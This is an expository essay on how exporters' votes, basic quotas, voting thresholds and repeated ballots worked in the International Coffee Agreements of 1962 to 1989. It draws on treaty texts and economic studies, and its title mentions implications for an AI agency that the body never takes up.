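# Votes and export quotas in the International Coffee Agreement, and what their link implies for an AI agency

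## What the coffee agreement controlled and who took part

The International Coffee Agreement is a series of treaties, beginning in 1962, between countries that export coffee and countries that import it. On and off between 1963 and 1989, these treaties limited how much coffee each exporting member could ship to the importing members, mainly to stop prices from collapsing. The International Coffee Organization, an intergovernmental body in London, administered the limits. Its members decided by weighted vote, and countries with a larger coffee trade held more votes.

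### Why coffee prices swing

Coffee grows only in the tropics, on trees that yield nothing for the first three to five years and then bear for another twenty-five to forty. Bilder (1963) explains in *The International Coffee Agreement* that growers therefore cannot produce much more until several years after prices rise. They also have little reason to produce less when prices fall, because their main costs are the land and the planting rather than the harvest, so they bring in the crop at almost any price.

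Coffee drinkers respond almost as weakly to price. Foli (1995), in *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability*, cites a short-run price elasticity of world demand of −0.19, so a ten percent price rise cuts consumption by about two percent. Two World Bank economists, Akiyama and Varangis (1989), in *Impact of the International Coffee Agreement's Export Quota System*, estimated elasticities of −0.13 for France, −0.17 for West Germany and −0.46 for the United States. In their model, supply also responds slowly. A one percent price rise increases Brazilian output by only 0.03 percent after two years and 0.36 percent after ten.

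Because both sides respond this slowly, a modest surplus or shortage moves the price a lot. High prices also lead to the next slump, because the trees that growers plant in good years all start bearing later. After the Second World War, strong demand and a run of Brazilian frosts pushed prices up, and growers planted heavily, above all in Central Africa. By 1955 there was more coffee for export than the world would buy. The average wholesale price fell from about 79 cents a pound in 1954 to under 35 cents in 1962. After a severe frost in July 1975 caused a shortage, the price of Brazilian coffee in New York rose from $0.68 a pound to $3.69 in less than two years.

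### Why exporters and importers both joined

Demand for coffee falls little when the price rises, which gives exporters a reason to restrict supply together. If the −0.19 figure is right, holding back two percent of world supply raises the price by roughly ten percent, and exporters as a group earn about eight percent more from less coffee. An exporter that holds back alone gives up sales, while its competitors also get the higher price. Brazil held back coffee on its own for decades. Between 1931 and 1944 it destroyed some 78 million bags of 60 kilograms each, more than the world drank in a year in the early 1960s, while growers elsewhere used the prices it was supporting to expand.

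Coffee brought in 51 percent of Brazil's export earnings in 1961 and about 60 percent of Guatemala's. Bilder estimated that a one-cent fall in the price would cost Latin America about $45 million a year.

Exporters therefore tried pacts among themselves, first seven Latin American countries in 1957, then fifteen in 1958, then a wider group in 1959 that included France and Portugal on behalf of their African territories. The 1959 pact slowed the fall in prices but did not stop it. Its members had set their quotas above what the world was likely to buy, and some exported more than their quotas allowed. No importing country belonged to the pact, so nobody checked the shipments on arrival.

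A coffee agreement could not be effective without the United States, which bought half of the world's coffee imports. The Eisenhower administration had generally opposed such agreements, but President Kennedy reversed that policy in March 1961. Foli reports that his administration feared economic failure in Latin America would spread communism, and that American coffee importers supported the change because they worried about disrupted supplies. At the Senate hearings of 1963, officials defended the treaty as foreign policy rather than as a benefit to consumers. The Senate approved it by 69 votes to 20. Because American support rested partly on foreign policy, it could weaken without any change in the coffee market.

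Importing members helped enforce the quotas at their own borders. Each shipment from a member had to carry a certificate showing where the coffee came from, and customs officers were to refuse coffee without one. Importers also agreed to limit purchases from exporters outside the agreement until its members accounted for 95 percent of world exports. The certificate system had problems at first. The organization did not rule until October 1964 that importers must turn away undocumented coffee from members, and some exporters then used invalid certificates.

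### The organization and its rules

The new organization began work in 1963 with 32 exporting members, which accounted for about 95 percent of world coffee exports, and 22 importing members, which accounted for about 90 percent of imports. These figures come from Dubois's *The International Coffee Organization 1963-2013*, a history written by a former head of operations at the organization's request. Every member sat on the International Coffee Council, the highest authority, and its chair alternated each year between an exporting and an importing country. A smaller Executive Board handled business between sessions. It had seven members from each side at first and eight later. An Executive Director ran the staff.

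The United Nations' text of the *International Coffee Agreement, 1983* defines an exporting member as one whose coffee exports exceed its imports, and an importing member as one whose imports exceed its exports. Exporting members together held 1,000 votes, as did importing members. This equal split followed United Nations rules for commodity conferences, which required that exporters and importers have an equal voice as groups.

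The Council controlled the flow of coffee from exporting to importing members. The global annual quota was the total that all exporting members could ship to importing members in one coffee year, which runs from October to September. An exporter's basic quota was the entitlement that the Council used to divide that total, or part of it, among the exporters. If the global annual quota is 50 million bags and a country's quota share is ten percent, that country can ship five million bags. If prices fall and the Council cuts the total to 45 million, the country can ship 4.5 million, although its share has not changed. All exporters could gain from a well-chosen total, but one exporter could increase its share only if others gave up some of theirs.

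For most important decisions, including those on quotas, the Council needed a distributed two-thirds majority, meaning two-thirds of the votes cast by exporting members and two-thirds of those cast by importing members. If every member voted, a proposal needed 667 of the 1,000 votes on each side. A plan with 900 exporter votes and 600 importer votes would fail, although it had three-quarters of all the votes. The rule gave importers a check on a scheme that restricted the coffee they bought, and allowed a large minority of exporters to stop a plan that most exporters and importers wanted.

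From August 1966, the organization tracked the prices of four groups of coffee. Two were washed Arabicas: Colombian Milds, mainly from Colombia, and Other Milds, mainly from Central America. The third group, Brazilian and other natural Arabicas, was unwashed and came mainly from Brazil. The fourth, Robustas, came mainly from Africa. Buyers can only partly substitute one group for another. Because climate and geography largely determine which coffees a country can grow, fixing each country's share of exports also came close to fixing the mix of coffees on the market.

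### The bargain of 1962

Delegates from 58 countries negotiated the first agreement at the United Nations in New York between 9 July and 25 August 1962. The fullest account is by Bilder, a State Department lawyer on the American delegation who chaired the group that drafted the text. He saw the bargaining closely, but from the American side.

From the start, exporters as a group would not let an international body direct their production or their stocks, and importers would not pay to store surplus coffee or to move growers into other crops. The agreement therefore relied on export quotas, which left growers free to keep planting. The surplus went into warehouses, where stocks reached 83 million bags in 1966, according to Foli.

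The conference nearly failed over how to divide the quotas. Brazil, Colombia and other established exporters wanted the treaty to fix shares based on past sales and available supply. The African producers, whose sales were growing, wanted shares that reflected potential output and could change with demand. Smaller countries wanted the quotas to account for their dependence on coffee. Late in the conference, the delegates agreed to start from each country's recent exportable production (output minus domestic consumption) and reduce it, with generally heavier reductions for larger producers.

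The basic quotas started from production statistics, but the final figures were negotiated. The main participants reached their deal at about 5:30 in the morning on 24 August, and Bilder judged that negotiating skill and bargaining power strongly affected what each country got. Last-minute concessions pushed the sum of the quotas above forecast world demand, so the delegates limited first-year exports to 99 percent of that sum. Seven countries, including Ethiopia and India, protested on the last evening.

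The delegates also had difficulty with votes. They readily accepted, as in earlier commodity agreements, that votes should broadly follow trade. But Brazil had almost 40 percent of coffee exports and the United States almost 52 percent of imports. Under a two-thirds rule with votes strictly in proportion to trade, either country could have blocked a decision alone. Other countries proposed that no member hold more than 30 percent of its side's votes. Brazil and the United States refused, and the conference settled on 40 percent. It also gave every member a few equal basic votes and provided that a single country could not defeat a proposal, so a large country needed at least one ally to block one.

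Bilder quotes the lawyer Metzger's 1954 explanation of why small countries accept weighted votes. Governments with the largest commitments expect the most influence over those commitments, and smaller ones can accept this if the treaty limits what a vote can impose and lets a dissatisfied member leave quickly. The coffee agreement allowed withdrawal on ninety days' notice. The threat of withdrawal also restrained the large traders, because a quota system becomes ineffective if enough exporters leave.

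### The agreements and the years with quotas

Four agreements cover the quota years. Each entered into force provisionally once enough governments had undertaken to apply it, and definitively some months or years later. The entry dates below come from Dubois, and the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *International Coffee Agreement 1983* (1986) confirms the last one.

| Agreement | Provisional entry into force | Definitive entry into force | When export quotas applied |
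|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1 July 1963 | 27 December 1963 | From the 1963/64 coffee year |
| 1968 | 1 October 1968 | 30 December 1968 | Until December 1972 |
| 1976 | 1 October 1976 | 1 August 1977 | From October 1980 |
| 1983 | 1 October 1983 | 11 September 1985 | Until February 1986, then October 1987 to July 1989 |

Sources disagree on two of these dates. Akiyama and Varangis put the start of the first agreement in October 1963 rather than July. The coffee year begins in October, and governments had wanted the system working by then, so their date probably marks the first full quota year. Foli puts the end of the first quota period in December 1972, after producers had failed to agree on quota levels for the 1972/73 season, while the International Coffee Organization's *Frequently Asked Questions* dates the system's collapse to 1973. The 1968 treaty's five-year term ran to the end of September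 1973, and members then extended it without its economic clauses, the provisions on quotas and prices. Most likely, the quotas stopped working in December 1972 and their legal basis ended the following autumn.

The 1976 agreement called for quotas to lapse when coffee prices were high and return when they were low. The 1975 frost had made coffee very expensive, so the agreement ran for four years without quotas. Quotas returned in October 1980, with a target price range of 120 to 140 US cents a pound. A drought in Brazil in 1985 drove prices up, and the organization suspended quotas in February 1986. Prices began to fall that spring. Quotas should have returned later in 1986, but according to Dubois, members could not agree on market shares, and quotas did not resume until October 1987. In July 1989 the Council failed to agree on new quota arrangements and extended the treaty without its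 economic clauses, which ended the quotas for good.

Quotas therefore applied for roughly sixteen of the twenty-six years between 1963 and 1989. The Council and its weighted votes continued throughout, even in the years without quotas.

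## How exporters' votes were calculated, 1962 to 1983

All four agreements divided most of the exporters' 1,000 votes according to the size of each country's coffee trade, but the measure of size changed. The 1962 and 1968 agreements used the basic quota, so a country that negotiated a larger quota automatically received more votes. By 1976 governments had replaced this measure with each country's average exports to importing members over four years. A larger quota then brought a country more votes only if it shipped more coffee, and only gradually.

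The rest of the system hardly changed. Each member held five basic votes, but the basic votes on one side could not exceed 150. The number per member therefore fell to four once a side had more than 30 members, and to three once it had more than 37. The 40 percent ceiling, or 400 votes, did not apply to proxy votes, which a country could cast for another on its own side. The Council calculated the distribution of votes at the start of each coffee year.

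The "remaining votes" were those left after the basic votes were allocated. The basis for dividing exporters' remaining votes changed, while importers' were always divided according to average imports. The averaging period was three years in the agreements before 1983 and four years in the 1983 agreement.

| Agreement | What exporters' remaining votes followed | Exporters without a basic quota |
|---|---|---|
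| 1962 | Basic quotas | No separate rule |
| 1968 | Basic quotas | Basic votes only |
| 1976 | Average exports to importing members in four listed coffee years | Basic votes, plus two to six fixed votes for the larger ones |
| 1983 | Average exports to importing members in the preceding four calendar years | Basic votes, plus up to seven fixed votes |

### Votes that followed basic quotas

Article 12 of the *International Coffee Agreement 1962* (HMSO, 1965), the British government's printed edition of the treaty, divided exporters' remaining votes in proportion to their basic quotas. Each year the Council also set every exporter's annual quota at the same percentage of its basic quota. The basic quota was therefore a shared base in its plainest form, a single number that determined both a material entitlement (how much coffee a country could ship relative to the others) and how many of the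 remaining votes it held.

At the start, basing votes on recent exports instead of basic quotas would have barely changed the votes of the two largest exporters. The annexes to the United Nations' *International Coffee Agreement, 1962* (1963) show that Brazil had 39.5 percent of all basic quotas and 39.2 percent of 1961 world exports, while Colombia had 13.2 percent of the quotas and 13.1 percent of the exports.

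The two rules give different results when trade shifts. The treaty fixed basic quotas for three coffee years, and they stayed in force after that unless the Council revised them by a distributed two-thirds majority. Votes were fixed along with them, so a country kept its votes when its harvests failed and gained none from growing exports until the other members agreed to raise its basic quota.

The United Nations' *International Coffee Agreement, 1968* (1968) kept the rule and added that exporters too small to have a basic quota received only their basic votes. It also includes a table of votes, which we can use to check that the rule worked as written. The 34 exporting members had four basic votes each, or 136 in total, which left 864. Brazil had 20.926 million of the 55.041 million bags in basic quotas, or 38.0 percent. That share of the 864 votes is 328.5, and Brazil's four basic votes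 bring its total to 332.5. The table lists 332.

| Exporter | Basic quota, 1968 (thousand bags) | Votes by the formula | Votes in the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 20,926 | 332.5 | 332 |
| Colombia | 7,000 | 113.9 | 114 |
| Haiti | 490 | 11.7 | 12 |
| Burundi | 233 | 7.7 | 8 |

The same calculation, rounded to the nearest vote, gives the correct number for every other country that had a basic quota and its own seat, so votes were directly linked to quotas. Eight African countries belonged to the African and Malagasy Coffee Organization, which joined as a single member and divided its votes internally.

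Because exporters' votes depended on their basic quotas, negotiating quotas also meant negotiating votes, whether or not anyone intended it. Brazil's share of all basic quotas fell from 39.5 percent in the 1962 annex to 38.0 percent in the 1968 one. With 864 votes to divide, that difference was worth about 13 votes, which could move without a separate decision.

In 1962 the delegates let several countries export more than their basic quotas would have allowed, but the extra coffee would not count towards votes. Haiti and the Dominican Republic could ship 20 percent more in 1963/64. Rwanda and Burundi, with a joint basic quota of 340,000 bags, could ship up to 565,000 in the third year if they proved they had the coffee.

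The 1968 agreement had a similar clause for five countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo could export as if its basic quota were 1.3 million bags, but its votes were calculated from the listed figure of one million. It therefore held 20 votes instead of the roughly 24 that the higher figure would have given it.

Negotiators could therefore raise a country's export quota without raising its votes, even though the general rule tied the two together. The footnotes also suggest that somebody cared about votes, since there was otherwise little reason to exclude the increases from the vote calculation. But this is weak evidence of a struggle for power, because the numbers were small and delegates may simply have wanted to keep special allowances from changing other countries' vote totals.

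### The change made by 1976

Article 13 of the United Nations' *International Coffee Agreement, 1976* (1976) based exporters' votes on past exports instead of basic quotas. Until the end of 1977, exporters with a basic quota divided the remaining votes in proportion to their average exports to importing members in the coffee years 1968/69 to 1971/72. From January 1978, the four-year window moved forward one year at a time. Governments had amended the 1968 agreement when they extended it in the mid-1970s, so the change may slightly predate the 1976 text.

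The reference period excluded the coffee years 1972/73 to 1975/76. The treaty contains no explanation for this, but those years included the breakdown of the quota system and the Brazilian frost.

Because of the omission, the votes for 1981 depended on exports from 1976/77 to 1979/80, when no quotas applied. For that one year, quotas had no influence on votes, which reflected what countries had sold in an open market. Quotas returned in October 1980, but the first coffee year under them did not count towards votes until 1982.

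Votes and basic quotas still had a common source at first. If quotas had returned during 1976/77, basic quotas would have been calculated, like votes, from average exports in 1968/69 to 1971/72. Votes would no longer have been derived from quotas, but both would have been based on the same measured exports rather than on a negotiated number.

The treaty's formulas for votes and basic quotas then began to differ. If quotas came back in 1978/79 or later, each exporter's basic quota was to be the higher of its old average and its average for 1976/77 and 1977/78. Votes were not based on the higher of two averages, and the period used to calculate them kept moving. By the time quotas returned, the two formulas used different years.

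The 1976 treaty also has an annex of vote totals, which lists 336 votes for Brazil, 114 for Colombia, 12 for Haiti and 8 for Burundi. Haiti's total, at least, cannot have come from the new formula, although the annex could be mistaken for the formula's first results. Haiti had no basic quota under the new agreement and was to receive six fixed votes on top of its basic votes. No country could have more than five basic votes, so Haiti's total could not exceed 11.

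The annex had a different purpose, which was to supply the vote totals for deciding whether the treaty could enter into force provisionally. That required at least 20 exporting and 10 importing members to have joined, with 80 percent of the votes on each side. In the annex, Haiti, Burundi and Colombia have the same totals as in 1968, and Brazil has four more votes. The drafters most likely carried over an existing distribution with some updates. The annex is therefore good evidence of roughly how many votes these countries held in the mid-1970s, but not of how the move to export averages affected their votes.

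### The formula of 1983

The 1983 agreement, which governed the quota disputes of the mid and late 1980s, dropped the list of years. In the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's edition of the treaty, Article 13 uses the preceding four calendar years instead. For an exporter with a basic quota, the rule can be written as:

**v = b + R × (e ÷ E)**

- **v** is the exporter's number of votes in a given coffee year.
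- **b** is the number of basic votes per member.
- **e** is the exporter's average annual exports to importing members over the preceding four calendar years.
- **E** is the sum of those averages for all exporters with a basic quota.
- **R** is the number of remaining votes. It equals 1,000 − (n × b) − F, where n is the number of exporting members and F is the total of the fixed votes for small exporters.

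The result had to be a whole number no higher than 400. Sales to countries outside the agreement did not count towards e.

Quotas do not appear in the formula and affected votes only through e, because an exporter under quota could not legally ship more than its entitlement to importing members. A country that shipped less than its quota allowed earned fewer votes than if it had shipped the full amount, whereas under the 1968 rule it would have kept its full vote.

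Small exporters listed in Annex 2 were outside the formula and held their basic votes plus a fixed number that did not change with their exports. Haiti and Burundi had seven fixed votes each, while Jamaica and Malawi had none. A listed exporter could ask the Council for a basic quota, but it then gave up its fixed votes and came under the formula.

Jamaica and Malawi both attached complaints about their quotas to their signatures. Jamaica objected that its quota had been cut from 40,000 bags to 17,388, although it had planned the development of its Blue Mountain coffee area around the higher figure. Malawi called its quota inadequate for its present and future production. A larger quota on the small exporters' list would not have given either country more votes, so these two governments were seeking coffee sales rather than power. Both were minor exporters, and their complaints don't show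 what Brazil or Indonesia wanted.

The 1983 text contains no vote totals for the large exporters, but the formula allows a rough estimate. The annexes name about forty exporting members, which would make b equal to 3, and the fixed votes add up to 44. That leaves about 836 votes to divide according to exports over the preceding four years, starting in 1979. In 1983/84 Brazil had 30.83 percent of the quota for exporters with a basic quota, and Colombia had 16.28 percent. If their exports over those four years had been in the same proportions, Brazil would have held about 260 votes and Colombia about 140.

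### How slowly a larger quota became votes

A hypothetical example shows how the 1983 rule differed from the earlier one. Suppose there are 800 remaining votes, total exports stay constant, and one country has long supplied 10 percent of them. It then wins a larger quota, fills it, and supplies 12 percent from the start of a calendar year. The table leaves out the country's basic votes.

| Full years at the higher share | Average share over four years | Votes under the 1983 rule | Votes if they followed quotas directly |
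|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 10.5% | 84 | 96 |
| 2 | 11.0% | 88 | 96 |
| 3 | 11.5% | 92 | 96 |
| 4 | 12.0% | 96 | 96 |

Suppose a country's share of exports rises from 10 to 12 percent and stays there. Its four-year average rises by half a percentage point each year, which adds four of the 800 votes distributed by share. If votes followed quotas directly, the country would gain all 16 votes at the next distribution, even if it could not fill its new quota. In both cases other exporters lose the same number of votes, because the total is fixed at 1,000.

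The real delay was longer, because the Council distributed votes in October and counted only complete calendar years. New basic quotas could first take effect under the 1983 agreement on 1 October 1984. Suppose the country's share rises to 12 percent on that day and its shipments are spread evenly over the year. In October 1985 the count covers 1981 to 1984, which includes only three months at the higher share, so the country gets 81 votes. It gets 85 in 1986, 89 in 1987 and 93 in 1988. It would get all 96 on 1 October 1989, the day after the agreement was due to expire.

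A government that sought a larger quota share in 1984 to gain votes would thus have had to wait until the end of the treaty to receive all of them, while the extra coffee sales would have begun at once. This made votes a much weaker motive for seeking quota in the 1980s than in the 1960s, but still a motive. The eventual gain was the same size under both rules, and a government that expected the agreement to be renewed on similar terms could reasonably have counted on receiving it.

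Votes could also change without a change in quotas. Quotas were suspended from February 1986 until October 1987, but exports to importing members in those months still counted toward votes. The votes for 1988/89 depended on exports in the calendar years 1984 to 1987, and quotas were suspended for about 20 of those 48 months. A country that sold more during the suspension gained votes without having to persuade the Council. The calculation averaged tonnage rather than yearly shares, so years with more trade also counted for more.

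### What votes cost

In all four agreements, each member contributed to the organization's budget in proportion to its votes (Article 24 of the first two agreements and Article 25 of the later two). Exporters and importers together held 2,000 votes, so each vote cost a member 0.05 percent of the budget. With the 1968 vote totals, Brazil would pay 16.6 percent of the budget, the United States 20 percent and Haiti 0.6 percent.

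The 16 votes in the example would add 0.8 percent of the budget to the country's contribution, or $80,000 a year on an invented budget of $10 million. The contribution rose at the same pace as the votes, so under the 1983 rule it too lagged four or five years behind the extra coffee income. A member could not keep its contribution down by taking fewer votes, because the formula assigned them.

A member that was more than six months late in paying lost its vote until it paid. It kept its other rights, including its export quota, unless the Council decided otherwise by a distributed two-thirds majority. It still owed contributions on the votes it could not use.

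From 1968, an exporter that exceeded its quarterly quota for a third time also lost its voting rights while the Council considered whether to remove it from the organization. The 1962 agreement allowed the Council to expel such a country, but its article on quota violations did not provide for suspending the country's vote.

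## How quotas were set and who could block them

Under the 1983 agreement, the Council set the total export quota for the year, then divided it among exporters. Article 28 required a distributed two-thirds majority for every decision on quotas. If the Council failed to agree, the treaty sometimes suspended quotas and sometimes kept them in force with the old shares. The value of refusing to compromise therefore varied by country and over time.

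### From the world total to one country's quota

Article 34 of the treaty (Foreign and Commonwealth Office edition) required the Council to set the global annual quota at its last regular session of the coffee year. The Council started from a forecast of how much coffee the importing members would drink. It then considered how much coffee those members would buy from each other and from countries outside the agreement, and whether their inventories would rise or fall.

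The smallest exporters came next. The countries listed in Annex 2, apart from Burundi and Rwanda, together received 4.2 percent of the total and split it by fixed percentages. Burundi and Rwanda each received 450,000 bags in 1983/84 and 470,000 in later years. Angola declared each July how much coffee it expected to have and received a quota for that amount, up to a limit.

For 1983/84, the Council divided the rest according to percentages that governments had negotiated and written into Annex 3. The example below assumes a total of 60 million bags. It leaves out Angola and deducts 470,000 bags for the Philippines, because the percentages in the annex add up to 100 without the Philippines.

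| Step | Thousand bags |
|---|---|
| Global annual quota | 60,000 |
| Small exporters, 4.2 percent | −2,520 |
| Burundi and Rwanda | −900 |
| Philippines | −470 |
| Left for the exporters in Annex 3 | 56,110 |
| of which Brazil, 30.83 percent | 17,299 |
| of which Colombia, 16.28 percent | 9,135 |
| of which the African and Malagasy group, 11.96 percent | 6,711 |
| of which Indonesia, 4.55 percent | 2,553 |

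Each country could normally ship a quarter of its annual quota every three months and carry any unused amount into the next quarter. If it shipped too much, the Council deducted 110 percent of the excess from its later quotas. When prices moved during the year, the Council generally raised or lowered all the larger exporters' quotas by the same percentage. Article 39 also let the Council introduce separate adjustments for each coffee group.

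An exporter that expected to fall short of its quota had to declare this within the first six months of the coffee year. The Council then passed the unused amount to exporters that had coffee to ship. Because exporters' votes depended on their actual exports to importing members, these transfers shifted some votes a few years later, although nobody had renegotiated a quota.

### The 70/30 division

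The Annex 3 percentages applied for only one year. From 1 October 1984, the Council had to divide the larger exporters' quota into two parts. The fixed part, at least 70 percent, was divided according to basic quotas, which the Council had to set by 30 September 1984 for at least two years. The rest, the variable part, was divided according to each country's share of verified stocks, meaning warehoused coffee that had passed the organization's checks. No country could receive more than 40 percent of the variable part unless the Council set a different limit.

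With a 70/30 division, the rule is:

**a = 0.7 × q + 0.3 × s**

- **a** is the country's share of the annual quota left after the deductions for small exporters.
- **q** is its share of all basic quotas.
- **s** is its share of verified stocks, up to 40 percent.

If Brazil's share of basic quotas had stayed at 30.83 percent, it would have received 33.6 percent of the annual quota with 40 percent of verified stocks, but only 27.6 percent with 20 percent of stocks. On the 56.1 million bags in the example, the difference is about 3.4 million bags a year.

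A country could therefore gain quota without winning a vote in the Council, by holding more unsold coffee than its competitors. This helped exporters whose production had outgrown their basic quotas, but it also rewarded them for growing coffee that the market did not need. It worked against a country whose stocks were shrinking. *The World Coffee Market and the International Coffee Agreement* (Pieterse and Silvis, 1988), a study based on research at the organization's London offices, describes Brazil as such a country and finds that its declining share of both production and stocks made decisions on quotas and prices harder. The stock rule may be part of the reason, since a fall in Brazil's stocks reduced its quota unless the Council raised its basic quota to compensate.

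The Council could raise the fixed part above 70 percent but could not lower it. Most of the quota followed basic quotas, which lasted at least two years. Changing them required two-thirds of the exporters' votes, counting those of countries that stood to lose. These rules made the division of quotas among producers inflexible, and Akiyama and Varangis report that importing countries complained about this.

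### From quota to votes

A larger basic quota could eventually bring a country more votes. Suppose a country's share of basic quotas rises by one percentage point, its share of stocks stays the same, and every exporter fills its quota. With a 70/30 division, the country's share of the annual quota rises by 0.7 of a point, and its share of exports rises by the same amount. After four full calendar years, the four-year average that determined votes has also risen by 0.7 of a point. If 800 votes are divided in proportion to exports, the country gains 5.6 votes, or about 1.4 for each full year at the higher share.

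Under the 1968 rule, the same percentage point would have brought eight more votes out of 800 at the next distribution. The 1983 rules made the gain both smaller and slower.

The result depends on the assumption about stocks. An extra 0.7 percent of 56.1 million bags is about 393,000 bags a year. If the country does not grow more coffee, it has to take these bags from its warehouses, while exporters that lost quota keep more coffee in theirs. Suppose verified stocks total 50 million bags, an invented figure. The country's share of stocks then falls by almost 0.8 of a point in the first year, which reduces its share of the annual quota by about 0.24 of a point. It loses about a third of its gain before the first full year of extra exports has affected votes. To keep the full 0.7 of a point, the country would have to produce more coffee.

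Exports, quotas and votes moved closely together, as the votes for 1984/85 show. *Rationalizing the International Coffee Agreement Virtually* (Coggins, 1993), an economic model of the Council's decisions, lists every member's votes for that year. Brazil had 252 and Colombia 142, close to the 260 and 140 that the formula suggested. Jamaica and Malawi, which had no fixed votes, had four each, so each member had four basic votes that year rather than three. The 821 votes left after basic and fixed votes were divided according to exports.

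| Exporter | Share of the 821 votes, 1984/85 | Share of quota in Annex 3, 1983/84 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 30.2% | 30.83% |
| Colombia | 16.8% | 16.28% |
| Indonesia | 5.0% | 4.55% |

These votes depended on exports from 1980 to 1983, and quotas had applied since October 1980. For these three countries, each country's share of the votes remained within about half a percentage point of its share of the quotas, although the treaty no longer tied the two directly. The comparison doesn't show which caused which, since negotiators had good reason to base quotas on what countries already exported. With 821 votes to divide, the extra point of basic quota in the example would bring 5.7 votes instead of 5.6.

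### How many votes it took to block a quota

If every member voted, 334 votes against on either side were enough to defeat a quota decision.

Coggins writes that the Council decided everything except rule changes by simple majority. For quotas this is wrong, because Article 28 sets the two-thirds requirement for the whole chapter that contains them. His list of votes is still useful. The largest holders were:

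| Exporters | Votes | Importers | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 252 | United States | 268 |
| Colombia | 142 | West Germany | 134 |
| African and Malagasy group | 104 | France | 87 |
| Indonesia | 45 | Italy | 62 |
| Uganda | 42 | Japan | 58 |
| El Salvador | 40 | Netherlands | 43 |

Neither Brazil nor the United States could block a quota decision alone if everyone voted. Brazil needed another 82 votes, which could come from Colombia, the African and Malagasy group, or a pair of mid-sized exporters such as Uganda and El Salvador. The United States needed another 66, which West Germany or France could provide but Italy could not.

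Brazil's opponents also had difficulty passing or blocking a plan. The other exporters together had 748 votes, so they could pass a plan over Brazil's objection only if they lost no more than 81 of them. Colombia's refusal alone would have been enough to defeat it. Blocking a plan without Brazil's votes required a broad group. Even Colombia, the African and Malagasy group, Indonesia and Uganda together had 333 votes, one too few to block it.

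These thresholds fell when members abstained or stayed away, because the treaty counted only votes cast. The Council could meet as long as members holding two-thirds of the votes on each side were present. At that minimum, 223 votes were enough to block, and Brazil had more.

Importers voted on both the total quota and its division among exporters. An importing country that accepted a total of 60 million bags could still vote against the way exporters proposed to share them. Article 4 allowed the European Economic Community to cast its member states' votes together on matters within its competence. In 1984/85 its ten members had 437 importer votes, more than the 400-vote ceiling for any single country and well above the blocking threshold. If they voted together, they could block any quota decision without help from the United States.

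### Repeated ballots and the supposed veto

Article 15 made it harder still for a single country to block a decision. When a proposal failed because of only a few opponents, the Council could vote on it up to three times:

1. If the first ballot failed because of three or fewer exporting members, or three or fewer importing members, the Council could vote again within 48 hours.
2. If the second ballot failed because of two or fewer on one side, the Council could vote again within 24 hours.
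3. If the third ballot failed because of a single exporting or importing member, the Council treated the proposal as adopted.

Holding each repeat vote required the support of a majority of the members present and a simple majority of the votes cast on each side. If no repeat vote was held, the proposal was rejected.

A single country therefore could not permanently block a quota decision if the others were determined to pass it. This rule mattered most when one country had enough votes to block a decision alone. In the 1968 vote table, the United States had 400 importer votes, which was enough, and Brazil had 332 exporter votes, two short of the threshold. By 1984/85 both countries were well below the threshold, so the rule mattered for them only when many others did not vote.

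Brazil and Colombia could still block a proposal if both voted no three times, because the third ballot overrode only a lone opponent. So could Brazil and the African and Malagasy group, which counted as one member for this purpose although it represented several governments. Three allies could also block a proposal if all of them voted no again on the second ballot. The repeat ballots gave the majority up to three days to persuade one of the allies to change its vote, which would usually leave the others short of 334 votes. Repeat ballots probably would not have worked against the European Community, because its votes belonged to ten separate members, though the treaty does not explicitly say how to count votes cast together.

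Brazil and the United States each had something close to a veto over the treaty itself, though neither had an ordinary veto over quotas. The agreement could normally enter into force only after governments with at least 80 percent of the votes on each side had joined, and amendments needed even broader acceptance among exporters. Both steps required formal acceptance by governments, so repeated ballots in the Council could not override a refusal.

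| Decision | Votes required on each side | Could Brazil or the United States block it alone with its 1984/85 votes? |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas | Two-thirds of votes cast | No, if everyone voted |
| Extending or renegotiating the treaty | 70 percent of all votes, and 58 percent of members | No |
| Entry into force | 80 percent of all votes | Yes, either |
| Amendments | 85 percent of exporters' votes and 80 percent of importers' | Yes, either |

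The governments that had joined could get around even the veto on entry into force by agreeing to apply the treaty among themselves. Without Brazil or the United States, though, a coffee agreement would have had much less effect on the market.

A large country could also threaten to leave. In April 1986, other producers, led by Colombia, were pressing for larger quotas, and Brazil said it might pull out if its own were reduced, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Brazil Says It May Pull Out of Coffee Cartel*. This fits the voting figures, since a country that could stop any cut by voting against it would have had less need to threaten withdrawal. However, governments also make such threats to improve their bargaining position.

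Whenever quotas applied, Article 45 required importing members to limit their purchases from a former member. From 1984/85, the limit was normally about 70 percent of their average purchases from that country between 1976/77 and 1981/82. If Brazil had left, it could have sold freely to countries outside the agreement, but exporting members that stayed could do that too. Brazil's threat to leave was therefore more credible if it expected the quota system to collapse after its departure, since the limit would then disappear.

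### What happened when the Council did not agree

The value of blocking a decision depended on what happened if it was blocked, and the 1983 agreement provided for two different outcomes. Under Article 30, if the Council failed to set basic quotas on time, quotas were suspended, whatever the price of coffee. Quotas could return only after the Council had set basic quotas and prices were low enough.

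Under Article 33, quotas could stay in effect despite some failures to agree. If the Council had set basic quotas but had not agreed on the other conditions before a coffee year began, quotas continued provided the average price was no higher than the top price at which the previous year's rules allowed quota increases. The Executive Director then set the global annual quota from an estimate of how much coffee members were using, and divided it according to the existing rules.

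This only gave the Council more time. It had to meet during the first quarter of the coffee year, and if it agreed on neither a price range nor quotas, the Executive Director's quotas were suspended as well.

Quotas could also end or return automatically as prices changed. They normally lapsed when the average price stayed at least 3.5 percent above the top adjustment price for 30 consecutive market days and the Council had already made all the planned quota increases. They were to return when the average fell to no more than 3.5 percent above the midpoint between the top and bottom adjustment prices. If those prices were 140 and 120 cents a pound, the threshold for lapsing would be 144.9 cents and the threshold for returning would be 134.55 cents. The Council could override these rules only with a two-thirds majority on each side, so a group with 334 votes on one side could protect an automatic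 result it liked.

| What the Council failed to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Set basic quotas | Quotas suspended until it set them |
| Agree on other conditions for the new coffee year, with prices low enough | Quotas continued on the existing division |
| Agree on a price range or quotas in the following quarter | The Executive Director's quotas suspended |

While basic quotas were in force, deadlock mostly helped countries that were satisfied with their shares, because they could refuse a new division and keep the old one, at least for a while. When basic quotas were about to expire, deadlock instead helped countries that expected to do well without quotas. They could refuse to renew the old shares, and once quotas were suspended, they could sell as much as they could ship.

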